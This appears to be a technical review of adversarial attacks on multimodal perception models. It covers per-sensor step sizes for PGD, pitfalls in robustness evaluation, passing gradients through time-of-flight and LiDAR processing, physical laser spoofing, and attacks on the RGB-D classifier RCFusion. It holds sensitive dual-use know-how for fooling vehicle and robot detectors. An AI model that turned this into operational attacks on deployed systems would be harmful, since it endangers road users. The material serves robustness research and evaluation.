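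The joint attack with a shared step of 0.01 fails after three steps because it has used only 3 of the 10 centimetres in the depth budget. Each step covers a third of the brightness budget but only a tenth of the depth budget. Someone who tested only this version would report that the detector survived a joint attack.

With budgets this small, FGSM would have done as well as PGD, since one full-budget step reaches *c* = 0.57 and *d* = 2.10. Iteration matters when the gradient changes direction. Suppose both budgets were ten times larger, at 0.30 and 1.0 metres. FGSM moves in one step to *c* = 0.30 and *d* = 3.0, where the score is 1.2. But once the brightness drops below 0.4, the depth gradient changes sign, and bringing the car closer lowers the score. PGD with steps of 0.03 and 0.10 metres starts reducing the depth at that point. It reaches a score of 1.14 after ten steps and 1.0, the lowest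 score within the budgets, after 24.

### Step sizes and the balance between sensors

A sensible step size depends on the budget and the number of steps. If the number of steps times the step size is less than the budget, the attack cannot use the full budget. If the steps are too large, the values jump back and forth across the allowed range without settling. Since the budgets for colour and depth have different units, each sensor needs its own step size.

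The changes to brightness and depth become even more uneven if the attacker drops the sign function. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a variant of FGSM that follows the raw gradient. In the worked example, the gradient for brightness is five times the gradient for depth, so the depth moves by less than 6 millimetres in three steps.

Normalising the camera and depth gradients together does not help, because dividing every entry by the length of the combined gradient fixes the size of the whole step but leaves the ratio between the sensors unchanged. That ratio depends on an arbitrary choice of units. For the same car and detector, if the attacker records depth in centimetres, the depth gradient shrinks from 0.2 per metre to 0.002 per centimetre, and a joint step of length 0.01 moves the car by less than a micrometre.

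The number of values in each input also affects its share of the joint step. If every gradient entry had the same size, a picture with 540,000 colour values would account for 86% of the step's squared length, and a scan of 30,000 points with three coordinates each would account for the other 14%.

One remedy is to measure each change as a fraction of its budget. In the example, using the full brightness budget lowers the score by 0.03 and using the full depth budget lowers it by 0.02, so the ratio of the gradients in these units is 3 to 2 rather than 5 to 1. Another remedy is to normalise each sensor's gradient separately and give each sensor its own step size, which is in effect what the sign method with two step sizes does.

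*Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation* (2022) addresses a related problem in training. It found that when a model learns from several inputs, the better-performing one usually dominates, and it corrects this by slowing that input's updates. An attacker with a separate hard budget for each sensor has little reason to do the same, because changing the depth data uses none of the camera's budget. Speeding up the weaker sensor's updates is enough. This reasoning does not apply to a joint attack that limits distortion with a single penalty, because the two sensors then compete.

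How much each sensor matters also varies between detectors. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) criticises attacks that perturb all inputs alike for wrongly assuming that each input contributes equally to the model's vulnerability. Cui and colleagues saw such a difference when they fed the data from their finished adversarial traffic cone to the detectors one sensor at a time. BEVFusion's confidence in the cone fell more with the altered LiDAR data, and DeepInteraction's fell more with the altered camera data. A ratio of step sizes that works well on one model may therefore not suit another.

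Gradients can also conflict even when their sizes match. *Band Together* (2026) studies attacks on recommender systems that use pictures and text. Different groups of users drive the picture and text gradients, so simply combining the two produces changes that work against each other. The same could happen in a detector if the camera gradient mainly lowers the score of one candidate box and the depth gradient mainly lowers that of another.

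### Random starts, momentum and adaptive optimisers

Depending on where it starts, PGD can end up at a poor local maximum of the loss. Attackers therefore usually run it several times from random points inside the budget and keep the best result. For a fusion model, each run starts from a random colour change within the camera budget and a random depth change within the depth budget.

Mądry and colleagues tested how much PGD's starting point matters by running it from 100,000 random points around each of five images from two datasets of small images. The final perturbations lay far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that PGD could have missed an isolated, much higher peak in the loss.

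Later work found that restarts help more than this suggests. According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), most attacks benefit from them, especially against models trained to resist attack. Results for small images also may not carry over to a detector with two sensors.

Momentum carries part of the previous movement into the next step. If the gradient for a pixel keeps changing sign, the movements partly cancel, and if it keeps the same sign, they build up. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, use the rule

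*x*(new) = *x* + 0.75 × (*z* − *x*) + 0.25 × (*x* − *x*(previous))

where *z* is the point that an ordinary PGD step would reach. A final projection keeps the result within the budget.

Their method, Auto-PGD, also adjusts the step size as it runs. It begins with a step of twice the budget, large enough to cross the whole allowed range. At set checkpoints, which fall after 22, 41 and 57 steps in a run of 100, it halves the step and returns to the best point so far if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. With the usual cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of 43 models, but the average gain was small. The strongest fixed-step version left the models with 54.84% accuracy, compared with 54.00% for Auto-PGD. Its main benefit is that users don't have to guess the step size.

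When Auto-PGD is extended to two sensors, each sensor's step size can start at twice its own perturbation budget. But the sensors share one loss, so a fall in the loss doesn't show which sensor's step was too large. Halving both steps is simple but may slow down a sensor that was making good progress.

Adam, an optimiser normally used to train networks, divides each value's step by the recent size of its gradient, which removes the imbalance between large and small gradients. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) notes that Adam often finds adversarial inputs sooner than plain gradient descent. However, Adam does not account for units, so it still needs a separate rate for each sensor. In the worked example, its first step at a rate of 0.01 would be 0.01 in brightness and 0.01 metres in depth, the same as the shared sign step that failed. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* also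 warns that simple clipping can interfere with some optimisers. Those that use past gradients may keep pushing a value against its limit after the current gradient has reversed.

### Simultaneous and alternating updates

PGD as set out above updates both inputs using gradients from the same backward pass. An attacker can instead update the camera image, run the model again, and then update the depth data. This requires two forward and two backward passes per round instead of one of each, but each update accounts for the latest change to the other input.

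The order can matter if the attacker finishes with one sensor before starting on the other. In the worked example, with budgets of 0.30 for brightness and 1.0 metres for depth, suppose the attacker first lowers the brightness to 0.30. The depth gradient then changes sign, so the attacker brings the car closer and the score reaches its minimum of 1.0. If the attacker instead moves the depth to 3.0 metres first, the brightness gradient becomes exactly zero and the attack stops at 1.2, above the minimum. Small alternating steps and random starts reduce this risk.

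Simultaneous updates are a sensible default for most purposes because they take less computation. Alternating between the camera and depth inputs is worth trying when a joint attack does no better than the stronger of the two single-input attacks. A joint attack can leave one sensor's data unchanged, so if it does worse than a single-input attack with the same budget, the optimisation has failed.

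### When a failed attack proves little

A successful attack proves that the model fails on that input, but a failed attack may mean either that the model is robust or that the attack was run badly. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) re-examined seven published defences, all for image classifiers, using 100 test images each. In the original style of evaluation, the models correctly classified between 32% and 95% of the attacked images. With corrected attacks, no model classified more than 9% correctly.

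An attack with too few steps can make a defence look stronger than it is. One of the seven defences, which combined several networks, had 48% accuracy against a 10-step PGD attack and 0% against a 100-step one. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack's success rate does not rise. For colour changes of up to 8/255, they expect most white-box attacks to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps. The defence in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) passes this kind of check, with accuracy dropping only marginally between 100 and 1,000 steps.

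In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) attacked a detector that takes a colour image and two depth maps, one from LiDAR and one from stereo. Ten PGD steps on the colour image cut average precision for cars from 93.5 to 14.3. A version with their defence kept 85.1 under a ten-step attack that took the defence into account. The 85.1 is much weaker evidence of robustness than the 14.3 is of vulnerability, because more steps could only lower it.

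A curve of loss against steps should flatten out before the attack ends. Pintor and colleagues consider an attack unfinished if the best loss has improved over the last ten steps by at least 1% of its total change. With two sensors, the curve can look flat too early. In the worked example with a shared step, the score drops by about 0.012 per step until the brightness reaches its limit, and then by 0.0017 per step. The slower drop looks like a plateau on a graph, but after three more steps the detector misses the car. Checking how much of each budget the attack has used helps to catch this. A flat curve can also come from a bad step size, so the evaluator should vary the step size as well as the number of steps.

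**Saturated losses.** When a model is very confident, the gradient of a probability-based loss can be so small that it rounds to zero. Pintor and colleagues found this in defensive distillation, a training method that produces extremely confident networks. When they used logits instead of probabilities, accuracy under attack fell from 95% to 1%.

Croce and Hein showed the same effect by dividing a model's logits by constants of up to 1,000. This left the model's decisions unchanged but restored the vanished gradients and made PGD far more effective. They proposed a loss that does not depend on the logits' scale. It subtracts the highest other logit from the correct class's logit and divides the result by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 10, 4 and 1, the ratio is 6/9, and it stays 6/9 if all three are a hundred times larger. The attacker tries to push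 the ratio below zero. The formula needs at least three classes, so it does not suit a detector that only distinguishes cars from background.

Evaluators can check for vanishing gradients by counting the zero gradient entries and trying more than one loss. No single loss is reliable in every case. Against one defence that rejects unusual inputs, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 2% with cross-entropy but only to 20% with the scale-free loss. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes a subtler problem, in which one term of a loss has a much larger gradient than another and steers the attack in a poor direction. The paper proposes changing the loss partway through the attack.

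**Masked gradients.** Some models contain operations that block the gradient or fill it with noise, without removing the adversarial inputs. Pintor and colleagues studied one network with a very jagged loss. They lowered its accuracy under attack from 67% to 9% by averaging the gradient over 2,000 slightly different copies of the input, taking more steps and correcting the implementation. Hard thresholds are another common cause of masked gradients. Zheng and colleagues protected a colour-and-depth classifier with a detector that rejects an input once a distance passes a fixed value. The detector's output jumps from 0 to 1 at that threshold, and its gradient is zero everywhere else. To attack their own defence fairly, they replaced the jump with a steep, smooth curve.

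A version of this failure is easy to overlook in fusion models. If a step in the depth processing blocks the gradient, *g*₂ is zero and the attack changes only the camera data, but the program runs without an error. Checking the size of each sensor's gradient separately catches this immediately.

Several broader checks come from Carlini and colleagues:

- Many steps should do more damage than one step.
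- A larger budget should never lower the success rate.
- Attacks that use no gradients, including random noise, should not beat gradient attacks.
- With no budget at all to restrain it, an attack should always succeed.

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes a defence called Sabre that failed the check on step counts. In Sabre's original evaluation, the model was more accurate against 100 steps of PGD than against one step of FGSM, which should have raised suspicion.

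The last check on the list depends on how the model fuses its sensors. If a late-fusion rule accepts a detection from either sensor, an unlimited attack on the camera alone cannot hide the car, so it should fail. An unlimited attack on both sensors should still succeed, and if it doesn't, the attack is broken.

A single run from the clean input, without restarts, may stop at a poor local maximum. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least ten random starts, and they count the attack as successful on an image if any run succeeds. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* points out that repeated attempts can exaggerate the attack's success on models with random components, because such a model will eventually make an error even on a clean image if tested often enough. It reports the probability of a correct answer instead.

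### Standard test suites and their limits

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a package that needs no tuning. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, a third searches for the smallest successful perturbation, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran the package on over 50 models from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls AutoAttack a popular benchmark and uses it to measure robustness.

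A model can pass AutoAttack without being robust. Pintor and colleagues ran both of its Auto-PGD versions on six well-regarded robust classifiers with no limit on the perturbation. The attacks failed on some images for every model, even though an attacker with no limit could replace the image with a picture of something else. The published accuracy of those models may therefore be too high. AutoAttack is also designed for a classifier with one input and one perturbation budget, so anyone testing a camera–LiDAR detector has to rebuild the attacks and the checks for that model.

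Even the choice of software affects the result. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attack implementations, allowing each the same number of forward and backward passes. They scored each by how close it came to the best result any of them achieved. On the same image dataset, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). Pintor and colleagues had earlier found that PGD in four popular libraries, including ART, returned the last perturbation even when an earlier one had succeeded.

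Zheng and colleagues used ART's PGD implementation to attack colour and depth, with 100 steps of size 0.05. The attack reduced the undefended model's accuracy to zero, so a flaw in the implementation could not have made the attack look much weaker than it was. Where accuracy stays above zero, as it does for their defended model at small budgets, a better implementation might find attacks that theirs missed.

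## Passing gradients through time-of-flight, depth-map and point-cloud data

To perturb depth data, projected gradient descent needs a gradient propagated backwards through the operations between the sensor and the network. Some of these operations are smooth, but others are discrete decisions, such as whether a pixel is valid or which grid cell a point belongs to, and these block the gradient as any hard threshold does. An attacker who edits the finished depth map has to propagate the gradient through only the last few operations, while one who shines light into the sensor has to propagate it through all of them.

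### From returning light to distance

If a direct ToF sensor's pulse takes a time *t* to reach a surface and return, the distance is

*d* = *ct* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light. One nanosecond of extra delay adds about 15 centimetres at any range, so the gradient passes through this formula as a constant factor.

The timer is harder to pass gradients through. Many newer LiDARs register single photons and sort their arrival times into the bins of a histogram. If the bins were one nanosecond wide and the software reported the fullest bin, a delay of 0.3 nanoseconds would often leave the reported distance unchanged. Jungerman and colleagues built a simulator of this process that is differentiable with respect to the sensor's properties, such as the shape of its laser pulse. They used gradients to fit it to a commercial LiDAR, and modelling these effects lowered the simulator's depth error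 by about 1.5 metres in a scene with a highly reflective sign. Their formula still assigns each surface to a bin with a hard test, which an attacker would have to smooth to get a full gradient with respect to the surface's distance.

Schelling, Hermosilla and Ropinski (2022), in *Weakly-Supervised Optical Flow Estimation for Time-of-Flight*, give the standard calculation of depth from an indirect ToF camera's four samples, *m*₀ to *m*₃:

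*φ* = arctan((*m*₃ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ − *m*₂))

*d* = *cφ* / (4π*f*)

Here *φ* is the phase lag in radians and *f* is the modulation frequency, the number of brightness cycles per second. Phases half a cycle apart give the same ratio, so software also uses the signs of the two differences. The phase repeats after 2π, which limits the unambiguous range to *c*/(2*f*).

At 20 MHz the limit is about 7.5 metres, and a phase error of 0.1 radians shifts the measured depth by about 12 centimetres. *Very Power Efficient Neural Time-of-Flight* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2018) used 6 MHz for indoor scenes. That extends the limit to 25 metres, but the same phase error then shifts the measured depth by 40 centimetres.

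### Weak returns and phase wrapping

The two differences in the phase formula can serve as the coordinates of a point on a plane. The phase is the point's angle around the origin, and the point's distance *R* from the origin is proportional to the strength of the returning signal. Moving the point a small distance *e* at right angles to the line from the origin changes the phase by about *e*/*R* radians, so a given change in the samples shifts the measured depth more when the signal is weaker.

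If *m*₀ equals *m*₂ and *m*₃ exceeds *m*₁ by 1,000 units, the depth at 20 MHz is 1.875 metres. Lowering *m*₀ by 50 units and raising *m*₂ by 50 increases the depth by 12 centimetres. For a darker surface at the same distance, where *m*₃ exceeds *m*₁ by only 50 units, the same change adds 1.32 metres. The signal also weakens with distance, so a surface 5 metres away returns a twenty-fifth as much light as it would at 1 metre.

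Not every weak pixel is a good target. Ordinary noise shifts these pixels as easily as an attack does, so a network trained on real ToF data has probably learned not to rely on them much. Cameras also discard the weakest pixels. On Chen and colleagues' camera, a pixel lost its depth value when its signal fell below 2.4% of the maximum.

The gradient grows without limit as *R* approaches zero. Dividing by *m*₀ − *m*₂ is also numerically unstable when those two samples are nearly equal, even if the return is strong. Schelling and colleagues keep the denominator away from zero by adding a tiny number with the same sign as the denominator.

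Phase wrapping is harder to deal with. A wall 8 metres from a 20 MHz camera appears at 0.5 metres. The gradient is correct within each cycle but doesn't reflect the jump at the end. Suppose a pixel reads 7.45 metres and an attacker adds 0.1 radians of phase to make the surface appear slightly further away. The gradient predicts a reading of 7.57 metres, but the camera reports 0.07.

Schelling and colleagues handle depth wrapping by reversing the gradient whenever the depth error exceeds half the range. Suppose the range is 7.5 metres, a pixel reads 7.0 and the target is 0.5. The ordinary gradient lowers the depth by 6.5 metres, while the reversed gradient raises it by 1 metre, past the point where readings wrap back to zero. They used this method to train networks that correct for movement between the four samples, rather than to attack a model. In simulated scenes with one frequency, their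 best network removed about two thirds of the depth error from motion, which is good evidence that gradients through the phase formula are accurate enough for optimisation.

Cameras usually resolve the ambiguity by measuring at several frequencies. With 20, 50 and 70 MHz, a combination that Schelling and colleagues used, the pattern of phases repeats only every 15 metres. An attacker would have to shift all three phases consistently, since otherwise the software might choose the wrong cycle. The software chooses a whole number of cycles, so no gradient passes through this step.

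### Rounding, holes and resampling

The camera or its software then processes the distances further before a network receives them. The table lists the common steps.

| Operation | Does a useful gradient pass? | Possible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Phase to distance | Yes, except at a wrap | Reverse the gradient beyond half the range |
| Rounding | No | Round only at the end, or use a slope of one |
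| Rejecting weak pixels | No | Fix the set of valid pixels, or smooth the threshold |
| Copying the nearest depth into a gap | For the depth value, but not for the choice of neighbour | Repeat the search at every step |
| Depth map to 3D points | Yes | None needed |
| Depth map to surface normals | Yes, except beside holes | Leave out the affected pixels |
| Counting points in grid cells | No | Soft counts |

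Rounding depth to whole millimetres loses little detail. If the software compresses a 10-metre range into the 256 levels of an ordinary grey image, however, each level covers about 4 centimetres and smaller changes can be lost. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Physical-World Optical Adversarial Attacks on 3D Face Recognition*, faced a similar problem with structured light, which projects stripes onto a face and calculates depth from their displacement. Their depth formula used whole-numbered pixel positions, which blocked the gradient, so they optimised the continuous phase of the stripes and rounded to whole pixels only after the last step.

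The alternative is to use a substitute gradient. The forward pass rounds as usual, so the loss is computed on the data the network would receive. The backward pass treats rounding as the identity function, with a slope of one instead of zero. This gives the attack an approximate direction to follow, which a zero gradient would not.

Many depth maps use zero to mark a pixel without a measurement. *Commodity RGB-D Sensors* (2019) explains that dark materials leave such holes in time-of-flight depth maps because they return no light. If an attack program treats the zero as a distance, adding 2 centimetres creates a surface 2 centimetres from the lens. The attacker therefore has to mask out the holes.

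Creating a hole in the depth data can also be effective because it deletes part of an object, but the gradient does not account for this. Replacing the camera's signal threshold with a smooth, steep curve would let the attack reduce a pixel's validity gradually. Zheng and colleagues made the same replacement for the threshold in their own defence.

A learned reconstruction can remove the threshold. Chen and colleagues trained a network to turn the four raw samples directly into depth. At a very short exposure of 200 microseconds, its average error was 10 centimetres, compared with 180 for the camera's normal processing. An attacker with white-box access to such a network could compute gradients back to the raw samples without rejected pixels blocking them, although Chen and colleagues did not test this. *DeepToF* (2018) also corrects ToF errors with a network, but its input is the camera's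 finished depth map. The gradient therefore stops at that map, and extending it to the raw samples would require a model of the camera's processing.

A LiDAR measures far fewer points than a photograph has pixels. Wang and colleagues fill the gaps in their depth maps by giving each empty pixel the value of its nearest measured neighbour. If one point supplies 12 pixels, the gradient for its depth is the sum of the gradients at all 12. Moving the point sideways can change which pixels copy it, but that choice is discrete and has no gradient.

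Their models also receive a second map, which records each pixel's distance from the point that supplied its depth. This distance changes smoothly as the point moves sideways, so it can recover part of the missing gradient unless the software has already rounded the point's position to a whole pixel.

Filling in the depth map also seems to weaken the attack. Wang and colleagues found AVOD, which uses a top-down map of the LiDAR data, much more vulnerable to shifted points than their detectors that use depth maps, and they halved its LiDAR perturbation budget to 0.15 metres for adversarial training. They suggest that the top-down map preserves each point's displacement, while projection and interpolation partly smooth it away. This is plausible, but AVOD also differs from the other detectors in architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

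Software estimates surface normals, the directions that surfaces face, from the differences between neighbouring 3D points. These differences are smooth functions of depth, so gradients pass through the calculation. Each pixel's depth affects its neighbours' normals as well as its own.

Surface normals computed from a depth map are very sensitive to fine detail. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 500 pixels faces a flat wall 2 metres away. Neighbouring pixels land 4 millimetres apart on the wall, and pushing one of them back by 4 millimetres tilts the estimated surface there by 45 degrees. Moving the entire wall back by 40 centimetres leaves its normals unchanged. An attack on a network that receives only surface normals should therefore produce fine ripples in the depth map rather than a uniform shift. Smoothing the depth map before computing the normals removes much of the ripples'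 effect.

### Soft counts for grid cells

Many LiDAR detectors divide space into cells and describe each cell by statistics such as how many points it contains, whether it contains any, and their average height. If a point lies 10 centimetres inside a cell's boundary, moving it by 9 centimetres does not change the count, so the count's gradient with respect to the point's position is zero. The average height does change as a point moves up or down within its cell, but its gradient does not capture the effect of the point crossing into the next cell.

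Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a weight. For a cell of length *L*, width *W* and height *H*, they start from

weight = (1 − *a*/*L*) × (1 − *b*/*W*) × (1 − *h*/*H*)

where *a*, *b* and *h* are the distances from the point to the cell's centre along the three axes. They calculate this for the eight cells whose centres are closest, and the eight weights add up to one. In one of their examples, the cells are cubes with sides of length 1, and the point lies 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 from the centre of the cell that contains it. The weight is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.504. The correct value is 1, so half of the point has leaked into neighbouring cells.

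To reduce the leak, they replace each distance with a steep S-shaped curve. For *a*, it is

*L*/2 + (*L*/2) × tanh(*μ* × (*a* − *L*/2))

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the whole expression is close to 0 while the point is inside the cell and close to *L* once it is outside. *μ* sets how rapidly the value changes at the boundary. With the default *μ* of 100, the weight in the example rounds to 1.0.

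A steeper curve is more accurate but has a useful slope only near the boundary. For example, a point might lie 5 centimetres inside the edge of a cell 1 metre wide. Along that axis alone, the formula with *μ* = 10 counts the point as just 73% inside, but the weight changes at a rate of 3.9 per metre as the point moves. With *μ* = 100, the point counts as more than 99.9% inside, but the rate drops to 0.009 per metre. With *μ* = 1,000, the rate is practically zero, as it was with the hard test.

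The attack results fit this trade-off. Cao and colleagues optimised the shape of a traffic cone to hide it from a camera–LiDAR system, and tested each value of *μ* on 20 scenes. The attack succeeded in 75% of scenes with *μ* = 10, 100% with *μ* = 100 and 60% with *μ* = 1,000.

The other statistics follow from these weights. A cell's soft count is the sum of its points' weights, and its average height is the weighted sum of their heights divided by the soft count. Occupancy needs a further step because it is 1 for any positive count. Cao and colleagues keep this rule in the forward pass but use the gradient of the count in the backward pass. The steep curve matters here too, because with the simpler weights a single point would usually make all eight surrounding cells count as occupied.

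To test whether gradients were worth this effort, they also tried a genetic algorithm, which varies and recombines candidate shapes without using gradients. It succeeded in 9 of 100 scenes after trying 2,000 shapes per scene. The gradient attack succeeded in all 100 with 1,000 shapes per scene, and needed 133 to match the genetic algorithm's final score. A more elaborate gradient-free search might have done better, but the gap is large.

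Both soft counts and substitute gradients can lead an attack to an input that fools the approximation but not the detector. The attack therefore succeeds only if the final input still fools the detector after the original processing, with hard counts and real rounding.

### Depth changes that a sensor could record

Even when gradients pass through every operation, an attack can move a point to a position that no sensor would report. Wang and colleagues let each LiDAR point move in any direction within its budget. A real scanner sends out each laser beam at a known angle and measures only the distance along it, so a physically possible change moves the point closer or further away on the same ray.

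To keep each point on its ray from the scanner, the attacker uses only the part of the gradient that lies along that ray. For example, if a point is 30 metres ahead of the scanner and 1.5 metres to the right, and the gradient for its coordinates points directly to the right, only 5% of the gradient's magnitude remains. An attack that works by shifting points sideways may therefore lose most of its strength.

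Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, built such limits into an attack that adds false points above a car. They describe each point by its distance and two angles and use the gradient to change only the distance. The angles come from a random start, which they repeat if the attack fails. Three further limits apply:

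- Each ray can hold one point, because LiDARs on autonomous vehicles often record only the strongest return.
- The vertical angle must match one of the scanner's lasers. On the HDL-64E, these are a third or half of a degree apart, which is 17 or 26 centimetres at a distance of 30 metres.
- All the false points must fit into a horizontal window of about 10 degrees, the most that Yang and colleagues expect a laser transmitter to cover.

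In simulations on KITTI data, 20 false points hid the car from a feature-level fusion model in 39% of trials, and 200 points hid it in 99%, with the camera image unaltered. These limits don't rule out an attack, although the test didn't use a laser or a real scanner.

Occlusion also limits how an attacker can change depth readings with physical objects. A sheet of cardboard in front of a car can reduce the measured distance from 30 metres to 28, but an object behind the car cannot increase it to 32, because the car blocks the light. An attacker with a laser can increase the distance if the scanner keeps only the strongest return, because a bright false pulse can replace the car's echo even if it arrives later.

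The change must also agree with the calibration between the sensors, which is the measured positions and angles used to project LiDAR points onto the camera image. Suppose the LiDAR sits 30 centimetres above a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If a false return moves a point from 30 metres to 15 on the same laser ray, it shifts by 10 pixels in the image. An early-fusion model would then combine the false distance with the colours of a different part of the scene. An attack program has to repeat the projection after every step, or it will optimise a pairing of colour and depth that the real system would never produce. For attacks with a physical object, Cao and colleagues use the calibration to place the same 3D shape in both the LiDAR scan and the camera image.

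Depth from a camera needs a similar restriction. Li and colleagues set the horizontal and vertical components of the gradient to zero, so each facial point stays at the same pixel and only its depth changes.

### Raw measurements and finished depth maps

Most digital attacks edit the sensor's output, which on a real device requires access to the data inside it. *Detecting Generated-Depth Injection Attacks on RGB-D Place Authentication* (2026) specifies where an attacker needs this access in a system that verifies a user's location from colour and depth. The attacker inserts forged depth after the sensor has measured the scene and before the device converts the depth into 3D points. If hardware protects that entire path, the attack is impossible.

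Attacks on raw measurements do not need this access because they reach the sensor from outside. The survey *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes an early attack that replayed a LiDAR's own pulses to make objects seem closer or further away, and a later one that used delayed laser pulses to create up to 10 false points. Light can also erase points. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) explains that a flood of rapid pulses can mask the real echo, because the receiver cannot distinguish foreign light from its own. The chip it proposes randomly varies its pulses to make them recognisable. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) used electromagnetic interference instead of light to disturb, add and remove points on five commercial LiDARs.

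These experiments show that outsiders can change raw LiDAR data, but they control individual points much less precisely than a gradient attack on a depth map assumes. An attacker therefore may not be able to reproduce a given optimised depth map with a laser.

Schelling and colleagues note that the depth calculated by an indirect ToF camera stays the same if all four samples rise by the same amount or grow in the same proportion. This suggests that an outside attacker could not shift the phase directly with a steady lamp, though the lamp would add noise and could overload the pixels. Light that pulses at the camera's own frequency affects the four samples differently and does shift the phase, most of all where the real return is weak. *Commodity RGB-D Sensors* mentions an accidental version of this, in which several ToF cameras interfere with one another.

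A depth-map budget is a poor guide to the effort a raw attack would take. By the same equations, a 5-centimetre change in depth at 20 MHz corresponds to 0.042 radians of phase. In the earlier example, this requires a change of about 42 units for the bright surface and 2 units for the dark one, but a depth-map attack with a uniform 5-centimetre limit treats the two as equal.

The software for a gradient attack on raw ToF samples largely exists. *Mask-ToF* (2021) uses a differentiable ToF simulator to design a pattern of tiny lens apertures and train a depth-correction network together. *Learning Neural Scene Representation from iToF Imaging* (2025) simulates an indirect ToF camera to reconstruct surfaces from its measurements. Both are meant to improve depth sensing, but an attacker could use a differentiable simulator to calculate how each raw sample affects a detector's output.

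Nobody seems to have published such an attack on an indirect ToF camera. The closest measured results are for other depth sensors. Li and colleagues passed a face classifier's gradient back through the phase calculation of a structured-light scanner, limiting each phase change to one stripe to stay in the correct cycle. They report that, on average, 95% of attempts to avoid recognition and 47% of attempts to impersonate a chosen person succeeded. *DepthVanish* (Xing and colleagues, 2025) optimised a printed pattern that misleads stereo depth, including that of a commercial Intel RealSense camera. Neither sensor measures the travel time of light, so these success rates do not apply to ToF cameras.

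## Attacks on models that combine colour and depth images

Many indoor robots carry an RGB-D camera, which records a colour picture and a depth map of the same scene. Zheng and colleagues carried out the most detailed gradient attack on a model that fuses the two. They attacked RCFusion, an object classifier by Loghmani and colleagues that joins colour and surface-normal features at several layers. Each of its two branches is a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, and a recurrent layer condenses their features into 100 numbers before the final classification.

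Zheng and colleagues used two image datasets. The RGB-D Object Dataset shows 300 household objects in 51 categories, and they tested the model on objects it had not seen in training. OCID shows cluttered indoor scenes. They trained on scenes with up to 20 objects and tested on scenes with up to 10.

| Model | Input | RGB-D Object Dataset | OCID |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCFusion | Colour and depth | 95.04% | 91.51% |
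| RCFusion | Colour only | 88.70% | 87.02% |
| RCFusion | Depth only | 82.03% | 40.35% |
| Plain ResNet-18 | Colour only | 87.65% | 88.08% |

Depth alone does badly on OCID because many different objects there, such as a ball and an orange, have almost the same shape. Adding depth to colour still helps on both datasets.

### Colour, depth and joint attacks

The main attack was PGD with an L∞ limit, applied to the colour input, the depth input or both. Attacking both inputs or colour alone reduced accuracy to zero with a small budget. Attacking depth alone also reduced accuracy to zero, but it needed a larger budget. The pattern was the same on both datasets, so clean depth data did little to protect this model when the colour input was attacked.

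Zheng and colleagues state their perturbation budgets on the scale of the preprocessed images, using 0.3 in their illustrated example, and give no conversion to intensity levels. Their depth attack changes the surface-normal image rather than the depth map. This gives colour and depth the same units, which makes the comparison between the two branches cleaner, but the depth budget becomes hard to relate to real distances.

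In the earlier example of a flat wall 2 metres away, moving one pixel back by 1 millimetre tilts the estimated surface by 14 degrees. If the software stores each component of the surface direction on a scale of 0 to 255, one channel changes by about 31 levels. A perturbation that looks large in the surface-normal image can therefore come from a very small change in the depth map, and an attacker who edits the depth map might find the depth branch much easier to fool than these results suggest.

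There is also an error in the other direction, because the attacker in this experiment sets three channels per pixel freely, whereas real surface normals are all derived from one depth value per pixel and must be consistent with each other. Some of the perturbed images probably match no depth map. It is hard to tell which error is larger without repeating the attack on the depth map itself.

The fused model may also withstand depth attacks well because it relies mostly on colour, since depth alone gives 40% accuracy on OCID. This can't fully explain the result, because a large enough depth perturbation reduced accuracy to zero. Zheng and colleagues also conclude that networks trained only on depth are less sensitive to small changes than networks trained on colour or on both.

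### Patches on the colour image

The second attack placed an adversarial patch on the colour image and left the depth data unchanged. The patches measured up to 112 pixels on each side, covering up to a quarter of the 224-by-224 image. Zheng and colleagues left out patches that also change depth, since an attacker would have to build an object with the right shape and colours, and 3D printers with precise colour are expensive.

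RCFusion and the colour-only ResNet-18 lost accuracy at about the same rate. RCFusion stayed slightly ahead, but its lead shrank as the patch grew. This lead is weak evidence that depth protects the model, because RCFusion started out 7.4 percentage points ahead on the RGB-D Object Dataset and 3.4 points ahead on OCID. At the largest sizes, some of the damage probably comes from the patch covering the object, as a patch of random colours would. But the patch does not cover the object in the depth map, so a model that could rely on depth instead should have kept a clearer lead.

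### Does similarity between layers explain the difference?

Zheng and colleagues tried to explain why colour is the weaker input by comparing the layers inside each branch. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) had applied to neural networks. For each layer, the method fills a table with the similarity between every pair of test images, calculated from that layer's features, and centres the table so that its rows and columns average zero. The CKA of two layers with centred tables *K* and *M* is

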